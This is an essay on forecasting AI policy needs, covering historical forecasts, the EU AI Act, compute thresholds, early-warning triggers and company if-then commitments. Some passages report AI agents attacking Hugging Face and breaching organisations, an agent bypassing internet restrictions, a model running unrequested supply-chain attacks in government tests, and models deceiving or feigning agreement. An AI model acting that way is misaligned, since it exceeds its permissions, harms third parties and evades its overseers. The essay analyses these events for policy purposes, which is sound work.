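Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. Before 2000, engineers warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. The lack of failures alone does not show whether the warnings were wrong or whether all the repairs were necessary. But some countries that prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that the warnings were partly exaggerated. For AI, comparing countries that acted on a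 warning with similar countries that ignored it would provide better evidence about the warning than the absence of harm alone.

A warning that does not come true can reduce demand for later policies. Leicht describes how some advocates used the threat of AI-designed pathogens to make AI risk vivid to officials. Their caveats got lost in short meetings and press reports. When later evidence suggested that the AI systems of the time posed limited biological risks, those advocates lost credibility, even if the danger from future systems was real.

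A forecaster can reduce these effects by stating what the forecast assumes, such as that no new law passes, or by sealing a dated copy and publishing it only after the event. A sealed forecast can't change the behaviour it predicts, though it also can't warn anyone. An organisation could choose at random which forecasts to publish and which to seal, then compare the outcomes to measure how much publication affects them.

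## How earlier forecasts of policy needs turned out

Some forecasts of policy needs are old enough to check against decades of events. Identifying which step from capability to remedy the forecasters got wrong is more useful than checking whether the predicted law passed. Passage is a poor test because demand for a policy does not always follow the need for it.

### Automation and jobs, 1966

American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed machines. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes an "automation panic" in which interest groups demanded that the government act but clashed over what it should do. In August 1964 Congress created a commission to study how technology would affect employment over the next ten years. By then unemployment had fallen to about 5%, and The New York Review of Books later pointed out that the economy was already booming.

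*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, forecast no sharp break in technical progress within the decade. It argued that total demand for goods and services determines how many people are out of work, while new machines largely determine which workers lose their jobs. Unemployment rises when output grows more slowly than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter working hours. Output grew by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and another 0.4 percentage points would have kept unemployment from rising. Growth then rose to more than 4.5% a year and unemployment fell, even though machines kept improving.

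The commission also looked ahead by considering how long innovations take to affect the economy. A study of 20 major innovations found that the average time from basic discovery to first commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after 1945. Innovations usually took some years more to affect the whole economy. From this, the members concluded that most discoveries that would matter economically by 1976 were already in an identifiable stage of commercial development.

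They were right that automation would not cause mass unemployment in the following decade, but wrong about the government and the economy. At their request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, assuming that officials would keep demand growing and unemployment at 3%. About 86 million people had jobs that year, and unemployment averaged 8.5%, mainly because of a recession that followed the 1973 oil shock. The labour force had also grown to about 94 million, rather than the roughly 91 million the projection implied. BLS later found that its projection of job growth for 1960–75 had been very close to the actual figure, so the number of jobs seems to have been easier to forecast than the number of people who would want one.

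Although the commission rejected the fear of mass unemployment, it recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families, government jobs for people who could not find other work, and 14 years of free public education. Congress adopted a few of its ideas in some form, such as insurance for private pensions in 1974, but the Senate blocked a minimum income plan that the House had passed. The blog Conversable Economist (2014) calls the fear of automation unfounded but considers the commission's priorities still relevant. The two views are compatible because many of the recommendations dealt with poverty, poor schooling and racial discrimination, which would have needed attention even without automation.

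The forecast is weak evidence that automation will never cause mass unemployment. Congress had asked only about the next ten years, and the chairman wrote that the commission had not tried to deal with the distant future.

### Computer records, 1973

In 1972 the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed a committee to study how computers would affect records about people. Most of its members probably felt no urgency at first. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses, and published their conclusions in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*.

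The committee carried out what would now be called a gap analysis. It predicted that existing law would not evolve to protect people from computerised records, because too few victims would sue. A person who lost a job because of a false record might never learn that the record existed, and few people could afford to sue over a small loss. The committee therefore proposed a code based on five principles:

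- Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records.
- People can find out what a record contains about them and how it is used.
- They can stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.
- They can correct their records.
- Whoever keeps the records must make sure they are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, "in great haste" in the final week of the session, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*. Watergate had exposed illegal surveillance by federal agencies, and the committee's principles had been available for more than a year, which makes the Act's passage a good example of Kingdon's policy window. The OECD adopted a revised version of the principles in 1980. The US Navy's privacy office credits that version as the basis of privacy laws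 in many countries (DON CIO, *Fair Information Practices*, 2010). Gellman (2025), in *FAIR INFORMATION PRACTICES*, finds that international agreement on the principles has lasted since the late 1970s.

The principles probably lasted because they describe record keepers' duties to people and contain almost nothing about how the machines work. The committee's other judgements fared less well. It wanted one code for government and business, but the Privacy Act covers only federal agencies. Congress passed separate laws for private companies on subjects such as credit reports and video rentals, as the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* explains.

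The committee also rejected a central regulator, because it doubted that one was necessary or could win public support. It thought that licensing every computer system would be complicated and costly. Sweden introduced licensing in 1973 and later abandoned it as computers spread, which supports the committee's view of licensing. But European countries kept independent data protection authorities that can investigate and punish without licensing every database. The committee relied on lawsuits for enforcement, although it had explained why people rarely sue. It hoped that punitive damages and class actions would solve this, but Congress limited the damages available. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the Act's rules and that other agencies have exploited an exception for "routine use".

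The committee also missed an important actor, the data broker. It thought of a record as part of a relationship between a person and an institution, such as a bank or a welfare office, in which both should have a say. But a data broker has no relationship with the people in its files, who have usually never heard of it and so don't know whom to ask for a correction.

### Nanotechnology in the 2000s

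Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials measured in billionths of a metre. In the early 2000s some people feared that tiny machines would copy themselves until they consumed the environment, a scenario known as "grey goo". A more practical worry was that a substance known to be safe might be harmful in the form of very small particles. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals. Two years later J. Clarence Davies, a former American environmental official, argued that existing US law was inadequate and proposed a new law requiring manufacturers to show that their nanomaterials were safe.

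Congress never passed such a statute. The Environmental Protection Agency tried voluntary reporting in 2008, but only about 30 companies took part at first. In 2017 it made some reporting compulsory under a 1976 chemicals law. The European Union also relied mainly on existing kinds of regulation. It required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials from 2013 and asked chemical manufacturers for specific data on them from 2020.

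Neither grey goo nor a public health disaster followed. The health worry had some basis, since a 2008 experiment found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice similar to that caused by asbestos. But the forecast that nanotechnology would need its own law looks wrong so far. Its main weakness was treating nanotechnology as a single category, which grouped sunscreen, tennis rackets and computer chips by the size of their parts. Size was a poor guide to danger, so regulators did better by examining particular materials in particular products.

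### Driverless cars in the 2010s

Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011. California followed in September 2012, when Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Legislators in many other states also acted before anyone could buy a ride in a driverless car. In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would eventually have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet ordinary safety standards, such as cars without steering wheels. The bill died in the Senate, and no manufacturer was ready to sell close to that many.

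Waymo, Google's sister company, opened fully driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early for Phoenix and much further off for most of the world.

The laws also focused on driverless cars, which turned out to be the wrong target. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excluded systems that need a human to monitor the road. Carmakers sold those systems in large numbers, and some drivers trusted them too much and stopped paying attention. In 2024 federal investigators linked misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

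Yet acting early had some value. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. It could act quickly because the 2012 law had led to a permit system. But an obvious gap in the rules may stay open for years if it does little harm. People had asked from the beginning who should get the ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the state's procedure for notifying the manufacturer did not begin until July 2026.

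### The Malicious Use report, 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers, including some from OpenAI and several universities, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered roughly the next five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

| What they warned about | The public record to 2026 |
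|---|---|
| Criminals imitate people's voices and faces | A British energy firm reportedly lost about €220,000 to a copied voice in 2019, and the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a fake video call in 2024 |
| AI does much of the work of hacking | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model for most of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets |
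| Terrorists turn drones and household robots into weapons | Armed drones spread widely, but armies at war drove most of the development |
| Fake media and tailored propaganda distort politics | Fakes became common, but researchers found little evidence that they decided major elections in 2024 |

The researchers described most of these capabilities and uses correctly. The timing varied, with voice fraud arriving within a year or so and largely automated hacking taking almost eight. In one of their fictional examples, a cleaning robot carried a bomb to a finance minister, but no such attack is publicly known. These judgements are rough because the report gave no probabilities and a claim like "AI will make attacks cheaper" is hard to prove wrong.

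Their recommendations concerned research practices more than laws. They urged officials to work with technical researchers, asked AI researchers to consider misuse before publishing, and suggested borrowing methods from computer security, such as hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also proposed exploring ways to let people use an AI system without giving them a copy of it. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for nine months. The next year it sold access to GPT-3 over the internet while keeping the weights. The GPT-2 delay now looks premature, because OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time it ended. But the practice of restricting access was already in place when models became more dangerous, although other companies' open-weight models limited its effect.

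The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not the kind of attacker the 2018 report described, because no malicious person had told them to break in. The report excluded accidents by design, so this was a limit of its scope and not a failed prediction. But a government that used the report as its list of threats would have watched criminals, terrorists and foreign states, and paid little attention to a company testing its own product.

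### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or assessing credit. A model that could do many different tasks had no single intended purpose, so it fell outside the scheme. The draft let the Commission add high-risk uses later, but only within areas already on its list, so the law could adapt only to new uses in areas the drafters had anticipated.

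The evidence they needed was already public. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020, ten months before the draft. Anyone who had used the 1966 commission's method of looking for technologies already in commercial development would have found it.

Some EU governments were considering how to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. A November 2021 compromise text of the EU AI Act mentioned general-purpose systems, mostly to establish that the law would not automatically cover them. France proposed duties for some of them in 2022. National governments adopted their joint position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left most of the details for later. The European Parliament and then the final negotiations produced a full set of rules only in 2023, with documentation duties for general-purpose models and extra duties for those posing "systemic risk". ChatGPT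 seems to have made an existing question urgent. The slow process helped, because a parliament that had passed the draft within a year would have had to reopen a finished law.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

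The Commission's stated reason was that the institutions were not ready. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies need technical standards to know what that means. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing those standards. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law. The drafters had allowed 24 months from entry into force for most high-risk uses, and the new date extends this to 40.

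The Commission also faced political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but proposed the delay that November. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Omnibus as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition, and think it already casts doubt on the EU's claim to have written a future-proof law.

Both explanations are probably true, and the duties on general-purpose models help to separate them. Those duties began on time in August 2025, despite strong objections from some companies, because a code of practice explaining them had been ready for a few weeks. This suggests that missing standards mattered a good deal. But the Commission also had the power to write its own specifications if the standards bodies were late, and officials more worried about harm than about competitiveness might have used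 it. The lack of standards created a problem, and the political climate made postponement the easiest solution. The need the drafters had identified was still there in 2026, and people whose job applications an AI system rejects have to wait 16 months longer for the protection.

### Compute thresholds

Policymakers who set a compute threshold are forecasting that training computation will continue to indicate which models are dangerous, and that the number of models above the threshold will stay manageable. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that only a handful of models had reached when negotiators agreed on it. President Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used at the time, to cover the next generation of models.

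The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations soon grew. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite data showing about 30 such publicly available models by April 2025, four months before the EU's duties began. In the dataset they used, there were four at the end of 2023.

To forecast later counts, they estimated how fast the total computation used for AI would grow. One source put growth at 3.4-fold a year, while past data showed 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this computation on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training computation among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

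| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each cell gives the median and, in brackets, the range they expected to contain the true number with 90% probability. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how concentrated the industry will be. At most two developers can work at the scale of the largest training run if that run uses half of a year's training computation, but up to twenty can if it uses 5%.

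Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This test was easier than a real forecast because they had used data from the same years to set some of the method's assumptions. They also warn that their figures are not counts of regulated models. Some models are never offered in Europe, it was unclear whether the Act covers image generators, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

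Another limit of such forecasts is that the policy they are meant to inform may be dropped. The 10²⁶ column was meant partly to inform the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule that used this threshold. Less than three weeks after the study came out, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule. The forecast is still useful for California, whose 2025 transparency act uses the same number.

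Training computation has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, use more computation to work through a problem at length before answering, and a training threshold does not count that computation. If developers shift computation from training to use, fewer models may exceed the threshold even as AI becomes more capable.

Training has also become more efficient. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces in its training data. For the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a third of the European threshold, yet in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's first full reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests.

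A fixed threshold can therefore become too low and too high at the same time. Dozens of models exceed it, so it no longer singles out the most advanced ones. It can also miss models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023, because matching their performance takes less computation over time. In 2024 researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. The British government had a similar problem and had to shift the whole scale of its AI scenarios within three years.

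A threshold tied to the largest existing model would solve only the first problem. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest, a number a regulator could plan for. But the threshold rises as the largest models grow, so a model with a fixed dangerous ability eventually falls below it. Kumar and Manning note that the better kind of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the leading models.

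Defenders reply that critics expect too much of thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Kumar and Manning cite, argue that computation should serve as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. Computation still correlates with capability and is easier to measure than other inputs. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until a model exists. If the filter selects a harmless model, officials can examine it and reduce the developer's duties.

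Treating a threshold as a filter is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, provided that the regulator has enough staff to examine them. It is less convincing about the models that thresholds miss, because it gives nobody a reason to examine models below the threshold. The EU reduced this risk by allowing the Commission to change the threshold and to designate models trained with less computation as systemic risks. A threshold is a reasonable way to find the few companies training the largest models, but the forecast behind it fails whenever a legislator uses it to find everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

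### Five kinds of error

The mistakes in these forecasts fall into five types, and some cases belong to more than one.

| Error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | The 2021 AI Act draft regulated purposes and missed general-purpose models; driverless car laws missed driver assistance |
| Wrong date | Driverless cars arrived late; European standards were not ready for the high-risk duties |
| Wrong actor | The 1973 principles assumed a relationship that data brokers do not have; the 2018 report did not cover AI developers' own accidents |
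| Real need, no capacity to meet it | The EU had high-risk duties but lacked standards and, in many countries, an enforcement authority |
| Need that never came | Policies for mass unemployment from automation by 1975; probably a separate American nanotechnology law |

Preparing for a need that never comes may waste little if the preparations are useful anyway, as better schools would have been in the 1960s. Expecting a need too soon can also do little harm, as with California's permit system, which sat mostly idle for years and then worked when officials needed it. Aiming a policy at the wrong thing is often worse, because officials who already have a law on driverless cars may believe they have dealt with automated driving. A lack of capacity is perhaps the easiest error to detect in advance, since anyone can check whether a standard exists or an authority has staff.

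These cases were chosen because they are well documented and influential, so they do not show how often such forecasts succeed. Forecasts that officials followed with good results, and warnings that everyone ignored, may leave little record. The classifications are also judgements made in 2026, and later evidence could change them. For example, asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer, so if carbon nanotubes have harmed the workers who began handling them in the 2000s, doctors may only now be seeing the first cases.

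## Early-warning indicators and rules that adjust

The storm surge barrier near Rotterdam closes when a computer predicts that the water in the city will rise three metres above the Dutch reference level. The engineers who finished the barrier in 1997 chose what to measure and the level at which the gates would close, without having to predict the date of any flood. In December 2023, the system closed the gates automatically in a real storm for the first time.

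Governments can prepare for some AI policy needs by choosing an indicator, which is a measurable sign that a need is approaching, and setting a trigger, the value at which an action agreed in advance begins. They also name someone to check whether the indicator has reached that value. For AI accidents, for instance, a government could track the longest hacking task that AI systems complete in official tests and start hiring investigators once that task reaches a stated length. An independent auditor would confirm the result, because otherwise the minister who has to pay for the investigators would also decide whether the trigger had been reached.

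Monitoring replaces only part of a forecast, because someone still has to judge which value of the indicator means a policy is needed. The Rotterdam gates can close within hours, but they took six years to build. A policy that does not exist yet needs a trigger well before the danger arrives, so that there is time to develop it.

### Choosing what to watch

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a three-step procedure for choosing indicators, starting with an event that somebody is worried about. The title refers to the birds that miners used to detect poisonous air.

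1. Researchers ask experts which milestones would have to come before the event. They ask people about what they know at first hand, such as the limits of the methods they use every day.
2. The experts draw a causal graph of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. They pick out milestones with many outgoing arrows, and bottlenecks that block the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

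Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with election manipulation. Researchers would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. The answer might be that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs. A skill that many others depend on, perhaps sentiment analysis (recognising the feelings expressed in a text), would become the canary, or early-warning sign. In another illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to map the obstacles to human-level AI, and suggested flexible memory as one of three canaries. They drew this map themselves, so it is an example of the method, not a panel's forecast.

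The method assumes that abilities arrive in sequence, with enough time between them for a government to act. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary ability could lead to others very quickly. Language models have since acquired many skills at roughly the same time, as developers trained larger models on more text. A map of separate language skills might therefore have given little warning of ChatGPT.

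The amount of computation that developers used might have given more warning. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, suggested tracking this for early signs of who was about to build highly capable systems. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. In 2018, for example, the Gender Shades research project found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. The following year, a US government agency tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and also found large differences between groups. A government that ran such tests continuously could see whether the differences were shrinking. It could also compare trends in AI's abilities, and spend more on cyber defence if AI was improving faster at attack than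 at defence.

Whittlestone and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a measurement body might produce information that no official needed, and recommended starting with small projects that answer a question a department actually has. They also predicted that if governments did not build such bodies, companies would pay for measurements that suited their own interests.

They expected governments to examine AI products as an ordinary customer could, without access to companies' internal information. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2021. Customer-level monitoring would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in a test. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for more access through compulsory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protection for employees who report problems.

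Some signs of change appear before anyone can measure them. For *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) asked 19 practitioners about "weak signals" in the use of data. One participant described a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate countdowns for red lights. The government had never released the timings, but the company had worked them out from how cars moved. Officials can't base a rule's trigger on an anecdote like this, but it may suggest what to start measuring.

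### How early the trigger must be

Suppose a need arises when an indicator reaches the value N, preparing the policy takes L months, and the indicator doubles every d months. The indicator doubles L/d times while the government prepares, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). To finish on time, the government has to start when the indicator reaches

trigger = N / 2^(L/d).

Suppose a need arises when AI systems reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The table gives the time horizon at which preparation must start.

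| Preparation time | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 36 months | 19 minutes | 4.5 hours |

If preparation takes 18 months and the time horizon doubles every four months, the trigger for starting is a horizon of about 7 hours. AI systems had passed that point by February 2026, when the horizon was about 12 hours, so a government that began preparing that month would finish about three months late. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger is about 27 hours. The government would still have time, but it could not tell when to start because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

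If officials misjudge the doubling time, they will start work too late or too early. If they wait until the horizon reaches 27 hours and it is doubling every four months, they will have about 10 months left for work that takes 18. If they start at 7 hours and it is doubling every seven months, the policy will be ready more than a year before anyone needs it. Slow testing also leaves less time to prepare. If results take two months to reach the government, the trigger at the faster rate falls from 7 hours to 5.

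The formula is less sensitive to N than one might expect. If the need arises at 80 hours instead of 160, the deadline comes only one doubling time earlier, which is four or seven months. A greater problem is that N may not correspond to any particular danger. *The Closing Window* points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to turn a test result into a level of risk. Two systems with the same time horizon could differ greatly in how well they help a criminal. The formula also assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, but it may speed up or stall.

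### False alarms and missed ones

Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they would rather monitor a little too much than miss an important change. This is sensible when the response takes few resources, but each added indicator makes a false alarm more likely. If a government watches ten independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Officials who had to mount a resource-intensive response every time would soon start ignoring the alarms.

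Waiting for two indicators to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. If two independent indicators each detect a real danger 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. It may be better to let a single indicator trigger a small step, such as closer testing, and wait for stronger evidence before doing anything that is hard to reverse.

An alarm can also come too late because people keep moving the trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to stop development if AI appears to deceive people or feigns agreement with its developers' aims. It argues that AI models have now done such things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. But nobody agreed to that trigger in 2020, and it is easy to invent one afterwards that events have already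 met. Deception by a weak model in a laboratory may also be less dangerous than it sounded. Still, the temptation to move a trigger is real, and people who set one can guard against it by recording why they chose the value and what evidence would justify changing it.

Companies can influence many of the indicators that would trigger rules against them. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. An AI company could get a similar result without cheating. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, expected developers to respond to a compute threshold by splitting a model into several products, each trained to just below the limit. A developer can also make its model look less capable by testing it half-heartedly, because some abilities appear only with better prompts, extra training or additional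 tools. Conversely, a model that has memorised similar tasks looks more capable than it is.

Outside testers with full access and unpublished tasks would help with both problems. A government should also use indicators that AI companies do not produce, such as insurance claims or victims' reports. These tend to rise only after harm has begun, so they are better for checking early warnings than for replacing them.

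### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted their own triggers before governments did. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes companies' promises to delay an AI model that has a certain capability if certain safeguards are not in place. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and that they have a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

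His detailed example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire capability", his term for what triggers the promise, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company whose model could do this would have to prevent even determined users from getting this advice, and store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it could not do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

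The ideal test would compare novices with and without the model, as Active Site's laboratory trial did, but have them try to make a real weapon. That would be unsafe, so researchers use substitutes. They can give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, or let them consult a human expert to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions on biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory once tests show that a model is close to the tripwire.

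People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept the same commitment to add safeguards if tests show danger. Those who expect danger next year think the safeguards will come soon, and those who never expect it think the company will only have to run some tests. But they must agree on what the tests show and trust the company to act when stopping is expensive. Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run, so outside auditors and regulation would have to follow. He thought regulators might have something usable to work with in about two years.

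He also allowed for an "escape clause", under which a company could abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Careful companies might fall behind careless ones without such a clause, but it makes their commitments weakest when competition is most intense.

### What companies did at their triggers

Companies have generally added safeguards when their models approached the lower triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant weapons threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, also as a precaution. Both decisions used the sort of buffer Karnofsky recommends.

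OpenAI originally had to stop developing a model if its risk after safeguards was "Critical", the highest level. The rules of the time, which Karnofsky quotes, also allowed release only if that risk was "medium" or below. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these scores with a more flexible rule that required sufficient safeguards for models with Critical capabilities during development as well as before release.

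On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). That month it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

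The trigger therefore changed what OpenAI did, but it delayed the model by weeks at most. Whether that delay was enough depends on the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The result does not measure the danger of the released version, but it shows how much depends on the safeguards.

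These events also show how little warning a company's own triggers give a government. OpenAI's first model rated High in cyber capability came about seven months before its first rated Critical. A government that started an 18-month project at the High rating would have been less than halfway through when the Critical rating came.

Anthropic revised its commitment to pause development before reaching the point where it might have had to do so. Its earlier policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

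Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest safeguards alone. Karnofsky had described similar weaknesses in 2024, and had joined Anthropic by the time it made these arguments.

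Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that a company can always say its rivals are close behind. If every leading company makes its promise conditional on the others, none of them has to stop. Anthropic's argument about competition is therefore a good reason to bind all developers with a rule instead of trusting promises that each company can rewrite.

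Companies have paused work in response to incidents as well as written pledges. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had breached three organisations. OpenAI stopped more of its work in September after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Both companies were reacting to things that had already gone wrong, which should be less common with an early-warning system.

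California's AI transparency act turns part of this practice into law by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and may change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The act would therefore make it unlawful for a company to violate its framework, but would not prevent the company from weakening the framework first.

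### Laws with adjustable parts

A legislature can make a law easier to change by delegating limited powers, setting dates for review, letting parts of the law expire, or allowing supervised experiments.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold, or add other indicators, through a "delegated act". Reuel and Undheim criticised the Act for having no provision to revisit the threshold, but the final text includes this one. The European Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, extendable by another three. The process could take well under a year, while the Act itself took more than three years. In the formula, a shorter L lets the government wait for better evidence before it starts.

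Delegated powers apply only within limits that legislators set. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but it could not use this power to replace the Act's whole approach to general-purpose models. The power lasts five years at a time, and Parliament or the national governments can refuse to extend it. These checks matter because changing one number can decide which companies bear heavy duties. Reuel and Undheim warn that adaptive rules can create uncertainty for companies and give industry more opportunities to influence the regulator.

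A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This suits a rule based on a doubtful forecast, because its supporters have to defend it again when more is known. But expiry depends on politics as well as evidence. The ten-year US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 also had an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause favours whoever benefits if the legislature does nothing, so it is risky for a safety rule whose beneficiaries are poorly organised.

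Regulatory sandboxes let a regulator learn from a few products before it writes rules for all of them. The AI Act requires each member state to provide at least one. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* argues that these small experiments give quick feedback and limit the harm of failure for both regulator and company. But sandboxes are a weaker source of evidence because companies volunteer for them. A business with a helpful medical product has good reason to apply, while one with a dubious product may stay away. A regulator can therefore use a sandbox to spot needlessly awkward rules more easily than missing ones.

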